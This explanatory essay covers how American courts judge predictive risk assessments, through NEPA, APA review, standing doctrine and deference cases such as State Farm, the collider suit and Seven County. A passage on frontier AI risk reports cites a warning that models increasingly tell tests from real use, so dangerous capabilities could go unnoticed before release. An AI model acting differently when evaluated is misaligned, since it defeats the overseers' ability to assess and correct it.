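# How courts judge whether a predictive risk assessment was adequate

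## What a court is asked when a forecast of harm is challenged

A predictive risk assessment estimates, before an activity goes ahead, how likely it is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Governments use these assessments when they license nuclear reactors, limit the chemicals that workers breathe, and approve new drugs. People who dislike the resulting decision often challenge it in court. The judge must then decide whether the assessment was good enough, when nobody yet knows whether the reactor will fail or the chemical will cause cancer. Most of the law on this question is American.

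American courts mostly ask what the government knew when it decided and whether it reasoned sensibly from that knowledge to its decision, rather than whether the forecast is true. A reactor may fail in its second year even if its risk assessment was careful, since unlikely events sometimes happen, and a carelessly assessed reactor may run safely for forty years.

Almost all risk assessments rest on several assumptions of fact, and some of those assumptions are untestable, as Davis pointed out in *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law* in 1985. Toxicologists can measure fairly precisely what a dose does to rats, but inferring its effect on people is much less certain. Epidemiologists study people exposed to the substance in ordinary life, and can rarely establish how much each person took in. Experiments on volunteers would resolve much of this uncertainty, but are mostly unethical. Assessors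 therefore have to fill the gaps with a mathematical model, and judges have little choice but to accept this because they have no better model themselves.

### Three families of cases

Many of the disputes concern the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, including the permits they give to private companies, but it does not dictate the outcome. In the Supreme Court's words, it "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." When an action may significantly affect the environment, the agency must write an environmental impact statement (EIS), which generally runs to 150–300 pages and takes up to two years. If the agency is unsure whether an EIS is necessary, it writes a shorter environmental assessment to decide. Most actions get neither, since about 95% of the more than 100,000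 federal actions a year that fall under NEPA belong to categories that agencies have already classed as normally harmless. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), which gives these figures, 1% or fewer lead to an EIS. One analysis found roughly one lawsuit for every 450 decisions.

Chemical regulation is the second family. The Toxic Substances Control Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act against an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, and a separate statute covers the workplace. An early workplace case, *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), shows that experts sometimes offer little help. The Secretary of Labor had cut the permitted level of asbestos dust from five fibers per milliliter of air to two, but gave employers four years to comply, and unions sued over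 the delay. According to Davis, one of the Secretary's experts expected no significant increase in disease from the delay, another saw no evidence that asbestos in itself causes cancer, and a third thought that nothing above two fibers could be justified.

Judge McGowan faced a case of deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. He concluded that "no precise prediction of increased harm can be made at this time," and so could not tell whether the Secretary was wrong about the danger. The court instead asked whether the Secretary had carefully identified the policy considerations behind the choice.

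The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not approve a new drug until its maker has shown, largely through clinical trials, that the drug is safe and that it works. In drug law, "substantial evidence" means the trial evidence a maker needs to show that a drug works, whereas in court review generally it means enough evidence that a reasonable mind could accept the conclusion.

Challengers include unions and companies as well as environmentalists and victims. Unions challenged an asbestos limit they thought too lax, and chemical manufacturers challenged a limit on workers' exposure to ethyleneimine. A drug company can sue when the FDA rejects its product as too dangerous. Under NEPA, plaintiffs usually complain that an agency played down a harm, but the Congressional Research Service found one who sued, and lost, over an agency's decision to write a full EIS when it could allegedly have skipped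 one.

### The agency, the record and the test

The defendant in all these suits is an agency, and most are brought under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 or use its tests. The Act defines an agency as "each authority of the Government of the United States," with exceptions that include Congress and the courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)* (2024). The Supreme Court has added the President to the exceptions.

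The judge normally looks only at the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had before it when it decided. In *Walter O. Boswell Memorial Hosp. v. Heckler*, a 1984 Medicare case, the federal appeals court in Washington said that the court should have "neither more nor less information" than the agency had. This rule keeps out hindsight, such as a study that appeared a year after the decision, and prevents the agency from handing over only the documents that support its decision. Challengers can add material if they make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior, which Hurst describes as the one exception the Supreme Court has recognized. Lower courts also make an exception when the record explains so little that no review is possible.

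The judge applies arbitrary-and-capricious review, the default test for agency decisions, to that record. The test is stricter than its name suggests, because the court asks whether the agency considered what mattered and explained itself reasonably. The court may not substitute its own view of the best policy, and judges are sometimes especially reluctant to disturb scientific predictions. The Supreme Court reinforced that reluctance for NEPA studies in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025).

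### The seatbelt case

The modern form of the test comes from a long dispute over seatbelts. In 1972 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit "passive restraints", which were airbags or self-fastening belts. Chrysler sued, and a court upheld the requirement. The department later suspended it, then issued a new version in 1977. Its highway safety agency estimated at the time that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. Opponents sued over that version too, and lost. In 1981, under a new administration, the agency repealed the rule, and insurers sued to restore it.

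The agency repealed the rule because its forecast had proved wrong. It had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags and 40% would have automatic belts. By 1981 carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of cars, and owners could easily detach most of these and leave them detached. The agency said it could no longer reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, and that such an uncertain benefit did not justify a cost of about $1 billion.

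The insurers won. For the Supreme Court, Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, listed four failings that would normally make an agency's rule arbitrary and capricious:

1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
2. It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
3. Its explanation contradicts the evidence it had.
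4. Its decision is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

The repeal failed most clearly on the second. Doubts about detachable belts did not justify giving up on airbags, which the agency still considered effective, yet the agency never discussed requiring airbags alone in its statement. In court, the carmakers' lawyers argued against an airbag rule, citing problems such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and public hostility. The justices refused to consider these arguments because a court can uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time.

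The part of the opinion on belts is more useful for anyone who writes forecasts. Surveys showed that drivers whose cars had automatic belts wore them at more than double the usual rate. The agency replied that those cars would not start with the belt undone and that their buyers were not typical, so the result might not carry over to everyone. The Court accepted that reply because judging how far a field study generalizes is within the agency's expertise and not the judges'. But it found no account of inertia in the agency's reasoning. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas a detachable automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody undoes it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts on some occasions, and the rule might well have turned many of them into regular users. White did not say that it would, because that was for the agency to work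 out, and the agency had not tried.

The Court also addressed the defense that nobody could know the outcome. An agency may act, or decline to act, because of serious uncertainty if the record supports it and the agency explains its reasoning. The agency cannot merely cite "substantial uncertainty", and it should generally explain why it did not look for more evidence first.

All nine justices agreed about the airbags, but they split five to four on the detachable belts. Justice Rehnquist wrote for the minority that the agency's explanation was "by no means a model" but adequate. Judges can therefore share a list of failings and still disagree about how much explanation is enough. That disagreement continues, and The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) urges the Supreme Court to keep the demanding version of the test. The Court still acts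 on the second failing. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), it put an air-pollution rule on hold because the EPA had probably failed to answer one public comment adequately, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) recounts.

### From filing to ruling

Judges take the questions in a fairly fixed order, and several of the early ones can end a case before the court examines the risk assessment. Congress has made these early requirements stricter for challenges to environmental studies. Under a law that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, challengers have 150 days to sue, down from what was often six years, and only people who commented during the public comment period can sue, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). A court that finds a flaw can now only send the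 study back for correction.

Suppose that in 2028 a federal agency licenses a company to store chlorine beside a river, after an environmental impact statement (EIS) puts the chance of a serious leak at one in 10,000 a year. A residents' association thinks the figure is too low and sues. To decide whether the case belongs in court, the judge first checks that the association has standing (a member must face a harm that the court can remedy), that it commented and filed in time, and that the license is final, since nobody can sue over a draft. All these conditions are met. The agency hands over the administrative record, and the judge excludes an engineer's report that the association commissioned after the license was issued. The judge then finds that the statute allowed the license and that the agency followed the required steps, such as inviting comments. After settling these questions,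 the judge turns to the forecast. The association complains that the leak rate comes from an older design of tank, but the EIS discusses the difference and gives a reason for thinking it small, so the judge rejects this complaint. The association also complains that the EIS doesn't mention floods, although several commenters raised them. The agency's lawyer replies that the site last flooded in 1911, but the judge can't use this explanation because it isn't in the record. The judge finds that the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem, and the association shows that the error mattered because floods could have changed the estimate. The judge sends the EIS back for correction and leaves the license in force, without ruling on the actual chance of a leak.

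### When a company writes the forecast

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also forecast harm. The most ambitious kind of forecast is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists an argument, evidence, an objective and a scope as the parts that a safety case for an AI model needs. The objective has to concern the outcome, so the developer must argue that the system is safe enough, not just that it ran the best available tests. That is a stronger claim than an EIS has to make, since NEPA requires only an informed decision.

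A risk report is a looser document in which a developer describes the dangers it looked for in a model, what it found, and which safeguards it put in place. Many developers have also published safety frameworks, which are the plans behind this work. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that issued or updated one in 2025. Most of these practices were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

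For a court, an AI company's risk report differs from the documents in permit and drug cases mainly in who wrote it. Companies supply much of the evidence in those cases too, but an agency has to accept or reject it, and the judge reviews what the agency did. An AI company is not an authority of the US government, so the APA does not require it to keep an administrative record or answer public comments, and no judge can set its risk report aside as arbitrary and capricious under that Act. Anyone who wants to challenge the report directly, as in the California suits of November 2026, needs a different legal basis.

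## Who can sue before the harm has happened

Federal courts decide disputes only for people who have something at stake, so a judge must find that the plaintiff has standing before reviewing a forecast. The plaintiff must show an "injury in fact", which is a concrete harm that affects them personally and has happened or is imminent. They must also show that the defendant caused or will cause the harm, and that a court order would probably remedy it. People who challenge a risk assessment have the most trouble proving imminence, since the harm they fear may be decades away or may never happen.

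Two other requirements concern timing. Under the APA, courts generally review only final agency action. The Supreme Court explained in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that the agency must have finished deciding and that legal consequences must follow from the decision. The dispute must also be ripe, meaning that it is not too early for a court to step in. In *Sierra Club v. DOT* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained that a court that waits may never have to rule. The case concerned a 2020 rule that let railroads carry liquefied natural gas without a special permit. The agency had suspended the rule before any train ran under it and was considering changes. The court heard the case anyway because the suspension would lapse on June 30, 2025, and because an agency could otherwise avoid review forever by proposing amendments.

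### "Certainly impending" and "substantial risk"

The U.S. Supreme Court has two formulas for how likely a future injury must be before someone can sue over it. The stricter one comes from *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), in which lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who often spoke with people abroad challenged a surveillance law. They expected the government to intercept their conversations and were already spending money to avoid it. A lower court let them sue because there was an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception. The Supreme Court rejected that standard by five votes to four. It held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that these plaintiffs had only a "speculative chain of possibilities". They also could not gain standing to sue by spending money to guard against a harm that was not imminent.

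In a footnote to the same opinion, the justices acknowledged that they had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, they presented the two standards as alternatives. The plaintiff was a campaign group that feared prosecution under an Ohio law against false election statements.

Read literally, the "certainly impending" test would shut out almost everyone who challenges a risk assessment, because harms such as a reactor accident are hardly ever certainly impending. The "substantial risk" test is less strict, but the Court has never said how large a risk must be to count as substantial. In *Standing Uncertainty*, Sand proposes measuring the risk by its expected value, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. On that reading, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing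 $10,000, and a terrible outcome could qualify even if it were very unlikely.

### A small risk spread over half a million people

The best-known case on probability concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required developed countries to stop making it by 2005, except for uses that the member countries agreed were critical. The EPA issued a rule that allowed 16.8 million pounds of new production under this exception. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert predicted that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

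In March 2006, three D.C. Circuit judges dismissed the case, finding the added risk "too speculative and hypothetical", in the words of ELR's summary of the ruling, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*. They had considered each member's annual risk, which seemed trivial. On rehearing, the EPA's own expert told them that annual figures were impractical and that lifetime risk was a better measure. The same judges reversed themselves in August, in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006).

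The pesticide industry's expert put the lifetime chance that the rule would give a person nonfatal skin cancer at about one in 200,000, and the EPA's expert put it at one in 129,000. From those odds, the judges inferred that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop cancer. The causal chain was short, since more production meant more emissions, less ozone and more illness. NRDC could therefore sue, but it lost because the agreements it relied on were not enforceable as American law.

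Between March and August, the judges changed the unit in which they counted the risk, though nothing about the pesticide had changed. They avoided the hardest question, which was whether any scientifically demonstrable increase in risk is enough. Other appeals courts had divided on it. They also left unclear whether NRDC's size was essential, because they called the individual risk sufficient and then mentioned the two to four members. A single plaintiff facing one-in-129,000 odds could therefore read the opinion as supporting their right to sue or as undercutting it.

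The Supreme Court cast some doubt on such arithmetic in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), a challenge by conservation groups to forest rules. The dissenters thought it likely that some member of such a large group would visit an affected forest, but the majority required a named member with a specific plan. Mank (2011) examines what this means for the methyl bromide ruling. He had argued earlier that *Summers* rejects probabilistic standing and that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test. The two rulings are probably compatible. NRDC could have named any of its members, because they all live under the ozone layer, whereas most members of a conservation group will never visit a given forest. The D.C. Circuit still relied on the methyl bromide decision in 2025.

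In 2008, the D.C. Circuit was less receptive to a suit by Public Citizen, a consumer group, which argued that some of its members would have car accidents that a stricter safety standard would prevent. The court called standing in such a case "substantially more difficult to establish" and dismissed the suit after examining the group's statistics. In *False Certainty*, Winters objects to this demand for numbers because a judge who decides how much added risk is enough is making the kind of policy choice that the standing rules were meant to keep away from judges, and because plaintiffs may have to prove much of their case before it starts. Winters would let anyone sue who shows a credible, particular harm, and would rely on other procedures to weed out frivolous suits. That seems right where the evidence is thin, though judges would then have to decide who can sue by judging what is "credible"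 rather than by using a number.

### A chain of other people's choices

Doctors who opposed abortion relied on a longer chain of predictions. In 2016 and 2021, the FDA had relaxed its conditions on mifepristone, one of the two drugs used in medication abortions. The doctors neither prescribed nor took the drug, but they predicted that the changes would lead to more complications, that some of the affected women would come to them for emergency treatment, and that they would have to take part in abortions against their consciences.

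In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) unanimously ruled that the doctors who sued had no standing. On the conscience claim, the justices were willing to assume that more women would need emergency abortions and that some would come to these doctors. The claim still failed because federal law lets doctors refuse to take part, and the plaintiffs had not shown that anyone could force them to. The doctors also claimed economic injuries, which the justices found too speculative or too remote from the FDA's decisions. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* reports that plaintiffs who object to the regulation of someone else must show a "predictable chain of events" and cannot speculate about what independent people will choose to do.

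The strength of the support for the links in the causal chain matters more here than the number of links. In the methyl bromide case, most of the links rested on chemistry and medicine, and both sides used the same model to estimate the result. NRDC's members also could not avoid depending on the ozone layer.

### The collider suit

The most extreme forecast to reach an American court concerned the end of the world. The Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer ring of magnets near Geneva, smashes subatomic particles together at very high energies. It belongs to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. In March 2008, before it started up, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii, without a lawyer, to stop it. They described three ways in which it might destroy the Earth:

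- It could make a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that would convert the whole planet into more of the same.
- It could make a microscopic black hole, into which the Earth would fall.
- It could make a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, which would set off another runaway reaction.

CERN's safety group had reviewed these dangers and found no basis for concern.

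Treaties protect CERN from legal process in its host countries, and a Swiss court dismissed a similar case for that reason. Sancho and Wagner therefore sued under the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). They argued that two American agencies should have written an environmental impact statement before helping to build the collider.

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii had to decide whether American involvement in CERN's collider was a "major Federal action", because NEPA requires an EIS only for such actions. She considered the government's share of the funding and its control over the project. The agencies had paid $531 million of about $5.84 billion, or 9%, and earlier courts had found no major federal action at 10%, 6% and 1.6%. She did not count money budgeted for running the collider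 because the government had not yet irreversibly committed it. On control, the United States had helped with 38 of roughly 1,890 magnets and two of the four detectors, but it was only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. The plaintiffs disputed this at the hearing but produced no written evidence.

Gillmor dismissed the case on September 26, 2008. By then the collider had run for nine days and broken down, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* She accepted that scientists disagreed and that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but wrote that Congress had not passed NEPA to move that debate into federal court. Under her test, a 9% share in a project counts the same however large the alleged harm.

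Wagner appealed and lost again, this time on standing. In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges held that even someone suing over a missing EIS must show a credible threat of harm. Wagner had shown at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and "[s]peculative fear of future harm does not constitute an injury in fact". The judges added that he would have failed the other two requirements for standing. The American government's failure to write an EIS would not cause the destruction of the Earth, because CERN ran the collider. An order against the agencies would not stop CERN, which the plaintiffs had never properly served with the lawsuit.

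The ruling is three pages long and sets no precedent. The judges did not discuss the physics or explain why they considered the fear speculative. Their points about control are stronger and would have been enough to end the case.

### How a judge could weigh such a claim

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, asks what a court should do if a suit to prevent future harm got past the early hurdles. American judges have occasionally stopped an activity merely because it was too dangerous. In a 1946 case, a railroad sued to stop a mining company from removing the pillars of coal that held up a Kentucky mountainside. The trial judge refused, since a landslide would kill people only if a train happened to be passing. The appeals court reversed, writing that "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds."

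The usual legal tests work badly for a global catastrophe. Courts sometimes order a temporary halt if a case raises serious questions and the balance of hardship tips sharply toward the plaintiff. The end of the world would always tip that balance, so the decision depends on whether the question is serious, and a judge cannot check the physics. The rules for screening expert witnesses don't help much either. Under them, judges consider whether a theory can be tested and whether scientists generally accept it. But the only test of the plaintiffs' theory might cause the catastrophe they fear, and most of the relevant scientists wanted the collider to run.

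Multiplying probability by harm works no better. If human extinction is an infinite loss, a probability of zero gives a risk of zero, while one in a trillion gives an infinite risk. Even with finite numbers, changing the assumptions can reverse the result. The judge and scholar Richard Posner had estimated that an earlier American collider would have a net cost of $100 million, using a one-in-10-million annual chance of catastrophe and $50,000 for each human life. Johnson changed the value of a life to $35,000 and the yearly research benefit from $250 million to $350 million, which produced a net gain of $1.1 billion. This is also a serious difficulty for Sand's expected-value reading of "substantial risk."

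Johnson's answer is to have judges estimate the chance that the scientists are wrong, using four questions that they can investigate without redoing the science:

1. Is the underlying theory new or changing quickly?
2. Could the calculations or data contain mistakes?
3. Is the group prone to groupthink or other unintentional errors of judgment?
4. Do the people who vouch for safety have something to gain?

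CERN did poorly on several of these. In 1999 physicists argued that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole, but by 2001 theorists had shown that the collider could make one if space has extra dimensions. Every author of the two main papers behind the newest safety argument had some tie to CERN. Johnson still thought disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a judge should stop the machine.

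Courts are well suited to these questions because they routinely examine witnesses for bias. The answers indicate how far to trust an assurance, but not how likely the disaster is. Much frontier research involves new theory and a small circle of experts, so a judge who relied on these answers alone could halt a lot of harmless work. A plaintiff should therefore also have to describe a plausible way for the harm to occur.

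### Neighbors and everyone else

People who live near a known hazard can establish standing much more easily. In the D.C. Circuit's *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), two environmental groups challenged a finding that severe reactor accidents have a small environmental impact. They lost, but the court found that they had standing in little more than a page. Their members lived near the reactors and wanted to avoid exposure to the risk of an accident, which the court accepted as an injury. The judges did not require the groups to show how likely an accident was, although the Commission considered such accidents extremely unlikely.

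The challengers in the gas-train case included the Puyallup Tribe, whose reservation lay next to a gas plant with a rail spur, and New York, which had already spent $29,000 training firefighters and expected to spend hundreds of thousands more. The court treated New York's spending as a direct cost of the rule, not as an expense the state had taken on in order to sue.

The usual justification for requiring plaintiffs to show that they are personally at risk is that courts protect particular people, while elected politicians handle dangers that everyone shares. If a shared danger were enough, anybody could challenge almost any policy in court. Living near a hazard such as a reactor is also useful evidence of personal risk, because few people dispute that a reactor can melt down or that its neighbors would be harmed first.

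This reasoning is weaker for a global catastrophe. Death in a worldwide disaster is as concrete and personal as death in a local one, and it would be odd if a hazard became harder to challenge once it threatened everybody. The case for requiring ripeness is also much weaker, because a court that waits for the first victim may act too late. The law doesn't strictly exclude shared risks. Ozone loss affects the whole planet, and in *Baur v. Veneman* (2003) another appeals court let a meat-eater sue over the risk of mad cow disease, which he shared with other people who eat beef. Physicists who filed a brief in the collider appeal argued that Wagner had no particularized injury, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), but the judges did not base their decision on everyone sharing the danger.

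NRDC had a model that both sides accepted and a defendant who controlled the hazard, and Wagner had neither. It is sensible to require that the defendant control the hazard, but requiring an agreed model is harder to defend where there is deep uncertainty, because it would shut plaintiffs out exactly when experts understand a danger least. A credible-threat test, with Johnson's questions to help the judge decide what is credible, would fit these cases better than geography or a numerical threshold. The problem now extends beyond physics. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asks whether anyone can sue over the existential threat that AI executives say their own technology could pose.

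For now, plaintiffs who fear a catastrophe have the best chance of being allowed to sue if they can also show a smaller, more certain harm from the same activity. The environmental groups in the gas-train case could sue because the extra trains would disturb their members' peace and quiet, and the judges then examined the risk of an explosion.

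## How closely the court looks

Once a challenger has standing, a lot depends on how closely the judge examines the agency's forecast, which the arbitrary-and-capricious test doesn't specify. To check that the agency considered what mattered, one judge may read its summary, while another works through the data and asks why the agency disregarded a particular study.

### Procedure or substance

In the 1970s two judges on the D.C. Circuit, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, disagreed about how judges without scientific training should handle scientific evidence. Bazelon wanted them to leave the technical merits to scientists and make sure the agency's procedure gave other experts a fair chance to find its mistakes. Leventhal thought judges had to learn enough of the science to follow the agency's reasoning, and should then give the agency room to choose. He described the court and the agency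 as a "partnership". Fisher, Pascual and Wagner (2015), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies*, contrast the judges' separate opinions in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in gasoline. Both judges voted for the EPA despite their disagreement over method.

The Supreme Court rejected Bazelon's approach in 1978, in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had expected waste from the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant to do no significant harm. According to Elliott (2021), in *Retiring “No Look” Judicial Review in Agency Cases Involving Science*, the Commission at first relied on a single official, who testified that the next storage plan would work although several earlier ones had failed. Bazelon wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion sending the Commission's rule back, and suggested ways to build a fuller record. The justices read his suggestions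 as orders, and held unanimously that courts generally cannot make an agency follow more procedures than the law requires.

The justices did not decide whether the evidence supported the Commission's conclusion. Another judge on the case, Tamm, had found nothing wrong with the procedure but thought the evidence too thin. The justices told the D.C. Circuit that it was free to agree with him and sent the dispute over the waste back to that court.

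### A repository that would never leak

The Commission had put its estimates for all reactors into one table, Table S-3. It listed the resources that a typical reactor's fuel supply and waste disposal use in a year, and the pollution they cause. The boards that licensed individual reactors had to use its numbers. For the long-term storage of the most dangerous waste, the number was zero. Although no such repository existed, the Commission assumed that the government would bury this waste several hundred meters down in a bed of salt, and that none of it would escape afterward. The Environmental Law Reporter (1983) quotes a hostile reading of the zero as meaning "no impact at all on the human race" for at least 250,000 years.

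The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in 1982 because the Commission admitted it was uncertain but barred the licensing boards from considering that uncertainty, so the uncertainty could never count against a reactor. The court did not base its decision on an expectation of a leak. NRDC, the environmental group in the methyl bromide case, also brought this case, and it did not dispute that the repository would probably work.

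In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to none. Justice O'Connor wrote that NEPA requires a "hard look", meaning that an agency must seriously examine the consequences before it acts. (Lawyers also use the phrase for close review by a court, of the kind Leventhal favored.) She agreed that significant risks must be able to influence the decision. But the Commission could weigh this risk once for all reactors, because waste from every plant would go to the same place. It had also disclosed the danger, explaining in its published statement that water might get in after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion. Its staff had modeled where contaminated water would flow and found the consequences insignificant. At the hearing, a lawyer defending the rule told the justices that even the person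 most exposed to this water would receive a dose roughly equal to natural background radiation.

O'Connor gave three reasons for calling the zero reasonable. First, the Commission used it only to license individual reactors and was working on storage methods and sites in separate programs. Second, the zero was a single entry in a table that deliberately overstated other harms, for instance by assuming that all the radioactive gas in the spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. Third, the Commission was "making predictions, within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science." A court reviewing this kind of scientific determination, as opposed to a simple finding of fact, must generally be "at its most deferential."

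The overstated harms may not make up for the understated ones. An overestimate in one row offsets an underestimate in another only if the errors are similar in size, and the Commission's own staff accepted that nobody could rigorously verify the long-term risk.

The forecast then went wrong for reasons that had little to do with salt or water. By 2021 nobody had built the repository, largely because of local opposition, and the waste was still in pools at the reactors, as Elliott recounts. No significant release had come to light. The Department of Energy applied in 2008 to build a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but President Obama later told it to withdraw the application (Meazell 2012, *Presidential Control, Expertise, and the Deference Dilemma*). Elliott argues that the case was never at the frontiers of science, because it depended on whether the country could design and build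 a secure store. Part of that question was political, and nuclear regulators have no special expertise in whether a community will accept a waste site. A judge can defer to an agency on how salt behaves and still ask why it is confident that the repository will be built.

### The railway in Utah

In 2025 the Supreme Court applied the same deference to an ordinary construction project. Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new lines, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and wrote an EIS of over 3,600 pages before approving the line in December 2021. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit canceled the approval, partly because the Board had noted but not fully analyzed the effects of extra oil drilling in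 the basin and extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part voted to reverse the lower court. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for a five-justice majority that some courts had reviewed environmental impact statements too aggressively, which delayed projects and led agencies to write ever longer documents. He said judges should not "micromanage" an agency's choices about how deeply and how widely to look, so long as those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness".

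Kavanaugh also limited what a study has to cover. The Board had to assess the railway's own effects, including indirect ones such as pollution that flows downstream. It did not have to assess the effects of separate projects that the railway might encourage, even foreseeable ones. The Board had no power over oil wells or refineries, which other agencies regulate. Kavanaugh compared the situation to a highway that might someday lead somebody to build houses nearby. He accepted that some cases are unclear, such as a ski resort and homes built next to it at the same time, and told judges to defer to the agency in those cases too if it draws a reasonable line.

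The rule sensibly avoids holding an agency responsible for something it cannot prevent, but it can produce lopsided assessments. The Board relied on the economic benefits of a line whose main purpose was to move oil, but did not have to fully study the harm from producing it. Many activities cause most of their harm through what other people do next, and an agency can now leave much of that harm out of its forecast.

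The opinion also widened O'Connor's remark. She had written that judges must "generally" be most deferential to predictions at the frontiers of science. Kavanaugh quoted "most deferential" but left out "generally" and the limit to the frontiers of science. He applied the phrase whenever an agency makes a predictive or scientific judgment in an impact statement or decides which effects count as significant. That covers almost every environmental forecast. The agency must still act reasonably and explain itself, as in the seatbelt case, but a challenger who has only a better estimate will lose.

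### Why forecasts kept their protection

A year earlier, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a different kind of deference. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 case, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now interpret statutes de novo, meaning they decide the question afresh.

*Loper Bright* does not give judges the same power over forecasts. The APA tells courts to decide questions of law, but it sets more lenient tests for an agency's factual findings and policy choices. Another reason is that judges are trained to read statutes, not to estimate how fast a canister corrodes. Kavanaugh illustrated the difference with NEPA's requirement for a "detailed" statement. A court decides what "detailed" means, but the agency mostly decides which details a particular study needs.

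The boundary between law and fact is less clear in practice. Suppose that a statute forbids a chlorine store if the risk of a leak is "significant". Whether a one-in-10,000 annual risk counts as significant looks like a question of law, while whether the risk really is one in 10,000 is a question of fact. An agency that announces "no significant risk" answers both at once. Challengers now do better if they can present a disagreement as legal, and agencies do better if they can present it as scientific. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Professor Aaron Nielson on the Dangers of a Post-Chevron “Science Charade”*, a summary by an advocacy group, reports Nielson's worry that agencies will present policy choices as conclusions that the science required. In *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, the legal scholar Emily Hammond, who earlier published as Meazell, urges courts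 to keep engaging closely with agencies' expertise. *Deference Realities* (2026) suggests that the rules on deference may have no effect on who wins, in which case all of this matters less.

### The argument over extra deference for science

Critics objected to extra deference for science almost as soon as courts offered it. In *Science, Technology, and Administrative Government* (1983), Yellin criticized a "super-deferential" approach, using the nuclear-waste litigation as an example, mainly because technical judgments and ethical choices are intertwined. An agency that decides how much proof of danger to require is also deciding who will be harmed if it is wrong. If a court defers to that decision because it sounds scientific, nobody outside the agency examines the ethical choice.

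Elliott makes a broader attack, arguing that O'Connor's remark was unnecessary to the result, that nobody had briefed or argued for a new standard, and that no court has explained how "most deferential" differs from ordinary deference. Lower courts nevertheless turned the remark into a doctrine. In the worst cases, which Elliott calls "no look" review, they declare that a subject is at the frontiers of science, cite *Baltimore Gas* and uphold the agency without discussing the challenger's arguments.

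Elliott's main example is *Hayward v. Department of Labor* (2008). A man had died of cancer after exposure to radiation at a government facility. To receive compensation, his widow had to show that the radiation had probably caused the cancer. The department used a computer program to estimate how likely that was, and refused to consider that his cancer was extremely rare, which she thought made another cause unlikely. The appeals court upheld the refusal, citing *Baltimore Gas*. But the case concerned the cause of a past illness rather than a prediction, and Elliott found no sign in the opinion that the department had any special expertise in radiation and cancer.

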